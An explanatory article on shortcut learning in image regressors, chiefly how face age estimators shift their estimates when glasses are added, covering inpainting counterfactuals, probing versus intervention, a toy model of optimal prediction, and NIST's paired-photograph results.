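# Shortcut learning in image regressors: measuring dependence on glasses and other accessories with inpainting edits

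## Image regressors, shortcuts and controlled edits

An image regressor is a model that estimates a continuous quantity from an image, such as a person's age from a portrait or the air temperature from a webcam's view of the sky. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) used an image editor to add glasses to portraits and found that their age regressor's estimates for the same people rose by about seven years on average. Wearing glasses doesn't change a person's age, so a model that responds to them this strongly will tend to overestimate the ages of young people who wear them, and people may be able to raise their estimated age just by putting on a pair.

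Online platforms increasingly use age estimates from faces to enforce minimum ages, commonly 13. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) defines the estimator as a function $f$ from images to real numbers, and the platform's check as a rule that admits the user in image $x$ when $f(x) \geq \tau$, with the threshold $\tau$ set at 13. Overestimating age by seven years would admit a 10-year-old but wouldn't change the outcome for a 50-year-old.

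### Training a regressor and scoring it

Training needs photographs of people whose ages somebody has recorded. The model produces an estimate for each one, a loss function turns the gap between estimate and true age into a penalty, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) in whatever direction lowers the total penalty. Two penalties are standard. For $n$ photographs $x_i$ with true ages $y_i$, they are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

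$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|f(x_i)-y_i\big|$$

Squared error gives large errors disproportionate weight. If three age estimates are off by 1, 2 and 12 years, the 12-year error accounts for 80% of the total absolute error but 97% of the total squared error. If the model cannot distinguish between the people in a group, training with squared error pulls its estimates towards their mean age, while training with absolute error pulls them towards the median.

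Ha and Bender took an existing image classifier, replaced its final layer with one that has a single continuous output, and froze all the other layers. Training on the ages in more than 500,000 face photographs could therefore change only the weight given to each existing feature. Other age estimators are classifiers that assign probabilities to age groups. Sarridis and colleagues convert those probabilities into a single number by taking the probability-weighted average.

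Mean absolute error (MAE) is also the usual score for a finished model, because it gives the average number of years by which the estimates miss, in either direction. In 2014 the American standards institute NIST reported an MAE of 4.3 years for the most accurate algorithm it had tested on a database of 6 million images, with 67% of estimates within five years of the truth. The seven models in the study by Sarridis and colleagues had MAEs of 3.2 to 9.0 years on children and young adults. A seven-year shift from glasses alone is therefore larger than the MAE of a good model.

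A low MAE does not rule out such a shift, because errors can vary widely around an average. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, trained an ordinary age regressor on photographs in which ages were unevenly distributed across ethnic groups. Its overall MAE was 7.4 years, but it was 4.3 years for combinations of age and ethnic group with more than 100 training photographs and 9.8 years for combinations with none.

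### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) is the standard account of such failures. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appear in other places, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

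A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Spurious dependence is a trained model's reliance on a shortcut. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation in the data may be real. Sarridis and colleagues make this point about facial hair, which has a causal link to adulthood, though a child can draw it on with a marker. Similarly, many people start to need glasses for reading in middle age, but teenagers can wear them too.

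Shortcuts are hard to notice because developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they set aside. In the toy example, at least three rules would pass such a test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on data from the same source can distinguish between these rules. Similarly, if people who wear glasses tend to be older in the training photographs, they will tend to be older in the held-out photographs too, so relying on glasses will improve a model's test score.

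Shortcuts affect predictions of a continuous target differently from those in the stars and moons example. Xu and colleagues compared a classifier that named digits with a regressor that estimated the angle of a rotated "2", using matched training data in which a background colour usually accompanied one part of the target range. When a digit appeared on a colour it wasn't usually paired with, the classifier mostly failed. The regressor's error grew smoothly with the distance between the true angle and the angles usual for that colour. It is therefore more useful to measure how many degrees, or years, a shortcut moves a regressor's estimate than to ask only whether it has an effect.

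### Correlation, encoding and dependence

Saying that an age model "has a glasses problem" can mean three different things, and people can easily treat evidence for one as proof of another.

One claim is that glasses correlate with age in the training data. This claim is only about the photographs, so anyone with labels for age and glasses can check it without a model, by counting how many people wear glasses at each age.

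Another claim is that the model encodes glasses, meaning that its activations (the numbers its inner layers compute) carry information about whether the face has glasses on. The common test is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the model, collects the activations $a$ for many images, and fits a linear map $\hat{f} = W^\top a + b$ to predict the feature from them. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is there. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear map cannot recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

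The remaining claim is that the model's output depends on glasses, meaning that adding or removing them while leaving everything else alone changes the estimate. The seven-year figure refers to this claim. Testing it requires changing the glasses and running the model again.

A feature can correlate strongly with a model's predictions without affecting them. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction for a bar whichever colour it had. An interpretability method based on correlations nevertheless gave colour the maximum importance score of 1.0.

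Encoding without dependence is just as possible, and a network small enough to check by hand proves it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021)

 contains one that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit computes $i+j$, another computes $i+j+k$, and a third simply holds $k$, but the output weights on the first and last of these units are zero. A probe recovers $i+j$ and $k$ perfectly from units that have no influence on the result.

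Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same kind of replacement could change the answer from one to two.

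*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports a similar result for the birth years of named people in the language model Llama-2-7B. The probe that fitted birth year best found a direction in the activations that the model hardly used. Swapping one person's value along that direction for another's brought the model's output no closer to the second person's decade than making no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data worse, but swaps along its direction roughly halved the mismatch. A successful glasses probe would therefore be a reason to test whether an age regressor relies on glasses, but it wouldn't show that the regressor does.

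In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured all three things for the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pictures. They computed a statistical association between compression settings and image categories, trained linear classifiers to recover the settings from frozen features, and recompressed images to measure the change in recognition accuracy. For camera settings, they trained models on data with weaker and stronger correlations. Stronger correlation was consistently associated with more interference in the models' predictions, but the results for encoding were less conclusive.

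### Comparing people and changing pictures

A difference between a model's estimates for people with glasses and people without does not show that the model depends on glasses. Suppose the wearers in a collection are 50 years old on average and the others 38. A perfect age regressor that made no use of glasses would still give the two groups average estimates 12 years apart. Comparing errors instead of estimates removes that gap, but the groups may also differ in lighting, pose, sex or the kind of occasion photographed. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, conclude that splitting a test set by the suspected feature can hint at shortcut learning but cannot confirm it.

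An intervention changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Goyal and colleagues state the difference in the notation of causal inference, where $do(G=1)$ means that somebody sets the feature $G$ to "present" whatever it would otherwise have been. With $G$ for glasses and $I$ for the image, the effect on a model's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(G=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(G=0)\big].$$

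Without the two $do$ operators, the formula compares different people, so the result also reflects everything else that distinguishes them. Goyal and colleagues wrote it for classifiers, but it also applies to models with numerical outputs. For an age regressor, the result is in years.

The choice of method can change the conclusion about a real system. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) examined software that classifies faces by gender. Earlier work on portraits of members of parliament had found higher error rates for dark-skinned women. But very few men in those portraits had long hair and almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so skin colour and hair length were correlated. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated synthetic faces that differed along chosen attributes, and asked human observers to rate what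 had changed. On these faces, error rates varied with gender, hair length, age and facial hair, and the skin-colour effect did not appear. The comparison on portraits still shows which people in a given population bear the errors, which is often what a regulator wants to know, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

The ideal intervention for glasses would produce two images of the same face at the same instant, one with glasses and one without. The images would differ only in the glasses and their physical effects, such as casting a shadow or hiding a crease under the eye. A trained regressor always returns the same estimate for the same image, so any difference between its two estimates would be due to the glasses.

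Goyal and colleagues could make such pairs exactly, because redrawing a red bar in green changes nothing else. Nobody can do this with photographs of people. Two real photographs differ in more than the glasses. A NIST demonstration shows a 58-year-old staff member with and without glasses, but his facial expression also differs, and age estimates from video of the same man vary by a few years from frame to frame. Editing a single photograph keeps the expression the same, but the editing model can change other things. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generative model can learn the correlations under study and produce cars when asked for bicycles. Similarly, an editing model that learned what glasses look like mostly from older faces might add a few wrinkles along with the glasses.

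### Diffusion models

Many current image editors, and the search methods that Ha and Bender built, rest on diffusion models. These learn to make images by learning to remove noise. In training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

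The step number $t$ sets the strength of the noise. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ starts near 1, where the picture is almost intact, and falls towards 0, where almost nothing of it remains; at $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$, for instance, the image enters with weight 0.5 and the noise with weight 0.87. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to estimate the noise. With an estimate $\bar\epsilon$ in hand, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image, as Weng and colleagues spell out:

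$$\bar{x}_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This estimate is blurry when the noise is heavy, so the model removes the noise in many small steps and makes a new estimate at each one. The process creates a new picture when it starts from pure noise, but if it starts from a photograph with only moderate noise added, the result is close to that photograph, with the fine detail redone.

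An inpainting edit repaints only a masked region of the image, such as the area around the eyes. One way to do this is to replace everything outside the mask, at every denoising step, with the original photograph at the matching noise level. A text prompt such as "a person wearing glasses" can steer what appears inside the mask. But as well as adding the frames, the model redraws the eyelids and the skin around the eyes, which show a person's age.

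## Why a model trained to predict age comes to use glasses

A face gives only a rough indication of a person's age. If people with glasses tend to be older in the training photographs, glasses provide some of the information missing from the rest of the face, so a regressor that uses them makes smaller errors on those photographs. How much glasses should change its estimates depends on how much the rest of the face indicates about age.

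### The best prediction in a small model

A small model with invented numbers makes this precise. Suppose the ages of people who wear glasses are normally distributed with a mean of 50 years, and the ages of everyone else are normally distributed with a mean of 38, both with a standard deviation of 12. A single number $W$ stands for everything else in the face that bears on age, such as wrinkles and skin texture. It equals the person's true age $A$ plus noise that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$ years and doesn't depend on age or glasses.

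The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average age of all the people who share a given $W$ and a given glasses status. The group mean $m$ typically misses a person's age by 12 years, and $W$ typically misses it by $s$ years. For normal distributions, the best compromise weights each of them by the inverse of its squared error, which gives

$$\hat A = kW+(1-k)\,m, \qquad k=\frac{144}{144+s^2}.$$

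Here $m$ is 50 for a face with glasses and 38 for a face without. If two faces have the same $W$ but only one has glasses, their estimates therefore differ by $(1-k)\times 12$ years, which is the effect of the glasses.

| Noise in the face cue ($s$) | Weight on the face cue ($k$) | Effect of glasses | MAE of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | none | 0 years |
| 6 years | 0.8 | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
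| 12 years | 0.5 | 6 years | 6.8 years |

If a face looks 20, so that $W=20$, and $s=12$, the best estimate is $0.5\times 20+0.5\times 50=35$ with glasses and $0.5\times 20+0.5\times 38=29$ without. Both estimates are well above 20 because 20-year-olds are uncommon in this population, so a face that looks 20 usually belongs to someone older.

The table also gives a rough sense of how large a seven-year shift is. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 report had an MAE of 4.3 years. In the small model, glasses would shift the predictions of an ideal regressor with that accuracy by only 2.4 years, and a seven-year shift would require the two groups to be 35 years apart on average. If the gap stays at 12 years, a seven-year shift requires $s$ to be about 14 years, which gives an MAE of 7.3 years. So a shift as large as the one Ha and Bender measured is hard to get from an accurate regressor that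 merely makes the best use of its training data, unless glasses and age are very closely linked in that data.

### Why the dependence helps until conditions change

Using glasses in this way lowers the error on the training distribution. If half the people in the small model wear glasses and $s$ is 12, the best rule has a mean squared error of 72, while the best linear rule that doesn't use glasses has an error of 80.

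If everyone's age stays the same but glasses are assigned at random, the glasses carry no information about age. The squared error of the rule that uses glasses then rises to 90, while the error of the rule that ignores them stays at 80. Using glasses therefore lowers the squared error by 10% when they are linked to age and raises it by 12.5% when they are not.

The model also accounts for the smooth growth in error that Xu and colleagues found in real regressors, using rotated digits. For people of age $a$, the best rule is off by $(1-k)(m-a)$ years on average. With $s=12$, it overestimates the age of 20-year-olds with glasses by 15 years on average, but has no average error for 50-year-olds with glasses. Much of the 15-year error isn't due to glasses, since the rule also overestimates 20-year-olds without them by nine years. Putting glasses on adds six years to the estimate at every age.

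### Whether the dependence is spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, starts from the same definition. The correlation between glasses and age doesn't fit this definition, because age is one of the causes of wearing glasses. The lens of the eye stiffens as people get older, so many of them need reading glasses. The influence runs only from age to glasses.

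*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) notes that tides have a larger range when nights are brighter, but only because the phase of the moon affects both. This correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, yet it is stable enough to be useful for prediction. By contrast, the correlation between glasses and age has a causal basis, but a teenager can break it by borrowing a parent's glasses.

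Few machine learning researchers actually apply the statistical definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and found that only 12 of them (4%) relied on a causal one. Most judged a correlation by what happens when a model uses it:

- 126 papers objected to correlations that fail on new data.
- 104 objected to correlations that are irrelevant to the task.
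- 80 objected to correlations that cause harm.
- 53 objected to correlations that a person wouldn't use.

Some papers gave more than one of these reasons, and the reasons can conflict. A person guessing a stranger's age might sensibly consider glasses, so a model that does the same is behaving much as a person would. It could still do harm if it let children past an age check. The correlation between glasses and age may fail on some new datasets and hold on others. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every possible change, and that researchers rarely specify which changes a model should withstand.

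Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, accept that the label is a judgement. In their informal definition, a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They then turn the judgement into a formal requirement. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if a feature had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

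$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. An age regressor that met this requirement for glasses would give the same estimate for a person with and without them.

Nobody can observe both versions of most inputs, so Veitch and colleagues worked out how this invariance shows up in ordinary data. The answer depends on whether the input causes the target, as when the text of a product review leads readers to vote it helpful, or the target causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review. They call the second kind of problem anti-causal. Estimating age from a face is anti-causal, because age produces wrinkles and changing a photograph doesn't change the age of the person in it.

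In an anti-causal problem, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the feature among cases with the same true target. So 44-year-olds who wear glasses should get the same spread of estimates as 44-year-olds who don't. In the small model, a rule that uses only $W$ meets this condition, while the best rule fails it by six years when $s$ is 12. If the input instead causes the target and a common cause links the target to the feature, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the feature across the whole population. That condition would be wrong for an age regressor because it would force equal average estimates for two groups whose true ages differ by 12 years on average.

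Choosing the wrong condition can make a model's dependence on a shortcut worse. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model to predict a product's category from its reviews, an anti-causal task, and then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. A training penalty that matched the causal structure made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, but a mismatched penalty made them more sensitive.

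Glasses fit this framework imperfectly. Its anti-causal diagram links the target and the unwanted feature only through a common cause or through how the data were collected, with no arrow between them. The guarantees about new populations assume that only these non-causal links change. But age affects whether people wear glasses, and that effect can change too, for instance when contact lenses become cheaper. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) includes the missing arrow in a simple model of classification, where the label causes each shortcut. If the core feature (the one the model is supposed to use) sometimes indicates the wrong label, the shortcuts carry extra information about the label, and ignoring them lowers accuracy on the training distribution. The small model of glasses has the same property whenever $s$ is above zero.

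Facial hair, like glasses, is an effect of age. Sarridis and colleagues contrast it with make-up and hair colour, which they regard as having no causal link to age, but they still consider it unsafe to rely on. They mention reports of minors who got past online age checks with a fake moustache.

Age affects both wrinkles and whether people wear glasses, so causal structure can't explain why wrinkles are an acceptable cue for an age regressor and glasses are not. People can put on glasses or a false beard in seconds, but a child can't easily acquire convincing wrinkles. We can capture this difference by defining a shortcut as a feature whose link to the target breaks when conditions change, whether or not that link was causal.

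### Why networks may rely on easy features too much

The best rule in the small model gives a baseline for how much reliance on glasses the data justify. Trained networks can rely on a shortcut more than such a baseline when it is easier to learn than competing features.

One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before, or instead of, complicated ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests it with collages that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object. A network with the usual activation function, the ReLU, relied mostly on the digit, the simpler half. Activation functions learned for the purpose shifted the preference towards either half. The bias can therefore be avoided when training by gradient descent, although with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features again.

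*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses the problem in an XOR task, where the answer depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone. The paper proves that an amount of training data sufficient to learn this pattern is no longer sufficient when the data also contain a simple linear shortcut.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data for a two-class problem with a core feature and a shortcut that correlated with each other. Even the statistically best classifier for such data makes some use of the shortcut, so they subtracted that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the trained network's. They call the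 difference shortcut bias, and it ranges from −1 to +1.

The core feature alone gave the right class 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied on it more than on the core feature. If the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they did so even when it was less predictive, and one network shown by Hermann and colleagues had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

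Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They trained a standard image network on scenes with a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on it, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. They also used photographs of birds against land or water, and made the background increasingly predictive of the type of bird. As they did so, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best classifier.

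Glasses cover a fairly small area, but their frames often have sharp, dark edges and sit in much the same place on every face. A network could plausibly extract them more easily than fine wrinkles. But Hermann and colleagues tested only classifiers, and none of their experiments involved glasses.

### Gradient starvation and the choice of loss

Another explanation is that learning an easy feature weakens the training signal for harder ones. Classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy, under which each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to wrong answers. Once an easy feature has made the model confident and correct on an example, that example hardly changes the weights, so the model doesn't learn the harder features in it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation".

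In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that, in a simplified version of a wide network with two features, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. This supports the explanation, although they had to tune the penalty separately for each hair colour.

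Their proof doesn't cover regressors trained with squared error. Under that loss, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the error in its age estimate. In the small model, a regressor that used only glasses would still typically be wrong by 12 years, so training would keep changing the weights until it also used the rest of the face. Alavi's analysis of classifiers found that gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) gives the shortcut a weight in proportion to its magnitude, even when the core feature is always right. By contrast, in the small model with squared error, glasses have no effect when a face cue is always right.

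### Excess dependence in regression

Regressors can still rely too much on a shortcut because of regularisation, which usually means adding a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. Suppose that the face in the small model reveals age exactly, so that the best rule makes no use of glasses. Now add a penalty of $\lambda k^2$ on the weight of the face cue, and leave the weight of glasses free of any penalty. This is an extreme version of the case where glasses are easy to extract, since an easily extracted feature needs only a small weight and so incurs little penalty. Once glasses have explained as much as they can, training minimises

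$$144(1-k)^2+\lambda k^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k=\frac{144}{144+\lambda}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $\lambda$ in place of $s^2$. A penalty of 36 therefore has the same effect on the weights as six years of noise, and glasses add 2.4 years to the estimate even though the face already gives the exact age.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general result for linear regression with many features. In their setup, the target depends only on the core features, and the shortcut merely correlates with them. To measure dependence on the shortcut, they replace an example's core features with unrelated ones and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original target. Without a penalty, the expected covariance is zero. But with enough training data, at the penalty that minimises error on new data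 from the same source, the covariance is positive and still increasing with the penalty. Developers who tune the penalty on held-out photographs will therefore tend to select a model with some excess dependence on the shortcut.

Removing the penalty isn't enough to fix this in a neural network. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and the networks still clearly depended on colour and background with almost no penalty. To explain this, they studied a network whose first layer is random and fixed. If it has far more weights than training examples, it behaves like a linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody has set one. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function. One common function made it large enough to cause dependence, while another made it about ten times smaller and the dependence nearly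 vanished.

How simple a feature is also affects how much these models rely on it. In another experiment, Bombari and Mondelli processed the backgrounds of 10,000 boat and truck photographs so that a few dominant patterns no longer accounted for most of their variation. The backgrounds became harder to learn from, and the models relied on them less. These experiments used a regression loss, but the targets were two categories coded as numbers rather than a continuous quantity such as age.

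Xu and colleagues studied what regressors learn internally when the target is continuous. They trained networks to estimate the angle of a digit on a red, blue or green background. When all three colours came with similar angles, the networks' internal features for the different colours overlapped. When each colour had its own range of angles, colour helped to predict the angle, and the networks learned features that split into separate clusters by colour.

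They found a related problem in a regressor that estimated air temperature from images taken by 47 outdoor webcams. Its average error was 2.3 degrees for combinations of camera and temperature with more than 100 training images, and 5.2 degrees for combinations with none. Some of that gap may come from a shortage of examples rather than reliance on the camera's identity, because the comparison doesn't hold the weather fixed while changing the camera.

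Ha and Bender trained only the last layer of the age regressor they tested, so training could not have formed new clusters for glasses. With only one layer to fit and so many photographs, the learned weights may be close to the best available for predicting age from the frozen features. But if those features represent a dark frame more clearly than a fine wrinkle, the face is in effect a very noisy cue to age, and even the best weights will make the estimate depend heavily on glasses.

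## What real photographs with and without glasses show

In the small model, people with glasses were 12 years older on average than people without. In real collections of photographs, the gap depends on who was photographed and why.

### Glasses and age in datasets and in the population

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits that researchers often use to train and test face software. Each portrait has yes-or-no labels for "Eyeglasses" and "Young". About one in 15 is labelled as having glasses, and roughly three-quarters are labelled young. Portraits with glasses are less often labelled young, but we can't work out the age difference in years from these yes-or-no labels. Annotators also judged youth by looking at the portrait, so the glasses may have influenced the label.

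IMDB-WIKI, a collection of more than 500,000 photographs from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia, avoids that problem because each age is calculated from the person's date of birth and the date of the photograph. The collection has no labels for glasses, however, so measuring the association requires running a glasses detector first.

Short-sightedness usually starts in childhood or adolescence, but many more people own glasses from their forties onwards, when they start to need them for reading. Photographs may not follow the same pattern, because people who need glasses only for reading may take them off for a portrait. Some kinds of photograph show no glasses at all. According to NIST's *daon_001*, a 2026 report card for one company's algorithm, applicants at US immigration offices took off their glasses before being photographed. A regressor trained only on such pictures could not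 learn that glasses are associated with age.

Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, used application photographs to compare the accuracy of age estimators across countries of birth. An algorithm could do very well in that comparison and still shift its estimates by several years whenever a person wore glasses.

### Why comparing wearers with non-wearers fails

The small model shows that comparing groups can reveal little. The table gives the results for four regressors when half the people wear glasses. Where the face is a noisy cue, the noise has a standard deviation of 12 years.

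| What the regressor uses | Average estimate, wearers | Average estimate, others | Average error, wearers | Average error, others | Effect of putting glasses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A face that reveals age exactly | 50 | 38 | 0 | 0 | none |
| A noisy face and glasses | 50 | 38 | 0 | 0 | +6 years |
| Glasses alone | 50 | 38 | 0 | 0 | +12 years |
| A noisy face alone | 47.3 | 40.7 | −2.7 | +2.7 | none |

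The first three regressors have identical group averages and no average error in either group, but their dependence on glasses ranges from zero to 12 years. Only one regressor's errors differ between the groups, and it ignores glasses. Its information about the face is noisy, so it pulls every estimate towards the overall mean of 44, which on average makes wearers seem too young and everyone else too old. Testing for unequal errors would therefore flag this regressor and miss the ones that do depend on glasses.

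Comparing people of the same age would fix this in the small model. It helps less with real photographs, because 44-year-olds who wear glasses may differ from other 44-year-olds in sex, ethnicity, occupation or sun exposure. Photographing the same person with and without glasses removes these differences.

### NIST's pairs of photographs

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) compared photographs of the same people with and without glasses to test the age-estimation algorithms that companies and universities submit to NIST. They searched webcam pictures from border crossings and found 16,677 pairs of photographs from 9,181 people aged 14 to 36. The pictures are poor because immigration officers take them under time pressure with inexpensive webcams, travellers often don't face the camera squarely, and bright backgrounds can leave faces dark. Each image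 measures 240 by 300 pixels, with about 38 pixels between the eyes on average.

For each picture, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the raw error, which is the estimated age minus the true age. The effect of glasses on one person is then the difference between two errors:

$$d=\big(f(x_{\text{with}})-a_{\text{with}}\big)-\big(f(x_{\text{without}})-a_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $a$ is the person's true age when the webcam took it. Subtracting the true ages corrects for the time between the two photographs. The report gives the maximum gap as "three months years", a misprint that could mean three months or three years. If a traveller is 20 in one photograph and 22 in the other, and the algorithm estimates 23 and 25, both errors are three years and $d$ is zero.

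Software, rather than people, labeled the pictures as with or without glasses. Labeling errors would usually make the measured effect too small. If 5% of the pictures in each group belonged in the other, and the errors were unrelated to estimated age, the measured average difference would be 90% of its true size.

The report's original edition, NIST (2024), covered six algorithms, and they didn't agree on the direction of the effect:

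- Dermalog's and Incode's algorithms overestimated age more with glasses than without, in both men and women.
- Yoti's did the same, but only in women.
- ROC's overestimated both sexes more without glasses.
- Neurotechnology's and Unissey's had large errors for people with glasses, whose ages they underestimated.

NIST also reported that four algorithms had larger errors with glasses for both sexes. They are presumably those from Dermalog, Incode, Neurotechnology and Unissey. If so, the last two gave lower ages with glasses than without. Glasses therefore seem to have raised the age estimates of three algorithms, one of them only for women, and lowered those of the other three.

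A learned link between glasses and higher age can't explain a lower estimate. Some developers may have trained on data in which glasses wearers were younger, as might happen in a collection with many short-sighted students. Or frames and reflections may hide creases around the eyes, and the algorithm may give lower estimates when creases aren't visible. In that case it would be responding to the hidden creases rather than to the glasses themselves. NIST tested the algorithms as black boxes, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

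The average effects were much smaller than seven years. The August 2025 edition charts the paired differences for 33 algorithms on scales marked from −2 to +2 years at most. For the six original algorithms, the marks run only from −1 to +1. Youverse's algorithm shifted by about one year in both sexes. Hanaoka and colleagues don't state which error they subtracted from which, and they describe the direction of the shift only for the original six.

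These results suggest that the seven-year shift Ha and Bender found with synthetic glasses is far from typical of commercial age estimators, at least for young people photographed by a webcam. They don't refute that finding, because the two studies tested different models and NIST's sample contained nobody over 36.

Other differences between photographs can affect age estimates more than glasses do. Hanaoka and colleagues also compared border pictures with application photographs of the same people, taken within two years of each other. For East African women, the median error of Dermalog's algorithm was 3.9 years higher on the border pictures. Glasses may account for a little of this difference, since they appear in some border pictures and in none of the application photographs. Most of it probably comes from the camera, the lighting and the angle of the head.

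### What a small average can hide

An average shift of one year can still change many decisions. Shops that may not sell alcohol to people under 18 often ask for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than a higher "challenge age", such as 25 or 28. In NIST's tests on application photographs, Dermalog's algorithm put 4.1% of 17-year-olds at 28 or over, and 13.4% at 25 or over. Adding three years to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the challenge age from 28 to 25, so it would more than triple the share of 17-year-olds who aren't asked for proof of age. If the share grows by the same factor with each year, adding one year would raise it from 4.1% to about 6.1%.

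The effect on individuals can also be much larger than the average. If glasses added four years to half the estimates and took four years off the rest, the average effect would be zero. The kind of frame could matter, since a thick black rim changes a picture far more than a thin wire one. NIST's error bars don't show how much the effect varies between people. To compute them, Hanaoka and colleagues recalculated each average 1,000 times on resampled data and took the range that covered 95% of the results. This range indicates how precisely they measured the average, and they note that it doesn't describe the spread of the errors.

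Pairing also does not fully isolate the effect of the glasses. It removes whatever stays constant about a person, such as bone structure or a tendency to look old for their age. Differences in lighting and expression should average out over thousands of pairs if they are unrelated to the glasses. But some things may well change along with the glasses. A traveller who puts in contact lenses may be more likely to put on make-up the same day, and an algorithm that responds to the make-up will then seem to respond to the glasses.

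The sample is also unusual because everyone in it was photographed both with and without glasses. It therefore leaves out people who don't normally wear glasses, including teenagers who borrow a parent's pair to get past an age check. Because few people under 37 need reading glasses, the sample also can't show how the algorithms treat the age group in which glasses are most informative.

NIST has also kept accepting new algorithms since 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes a May 2026 update with new entries from Dermalog, Innovatrics, Cognitec and Entrust. The directions of the effects found for the six original algorithms may not hold for their successors.

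### One man on video

NIST's demonstration with a 58-year-old staff member controls the conditions much more tightly. Patrick Grother, one of the report's authors, filmed himself on his phone for 60 seconds, wearing thick-rimmed glasses for the first half only. He talked, smiled and frowned in both halves. NIST ran the six original algorithms on 1,688 frames of the video, and the estimates tended to be higher in the half with glasses.

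A video like this avoids several problems with the border pictures. The camera is the same, the person doesn't age, and nobody needs software to work out when he took the glasses off. But Grother wore the glasses only in the first half, so anything else that changed during the minute, such as how he held the phone, could have contributed to the difference. Putting the glasses on and taking them off several times in random order would have dealt with this. His expressions also may not have matched exactly between the two halves.

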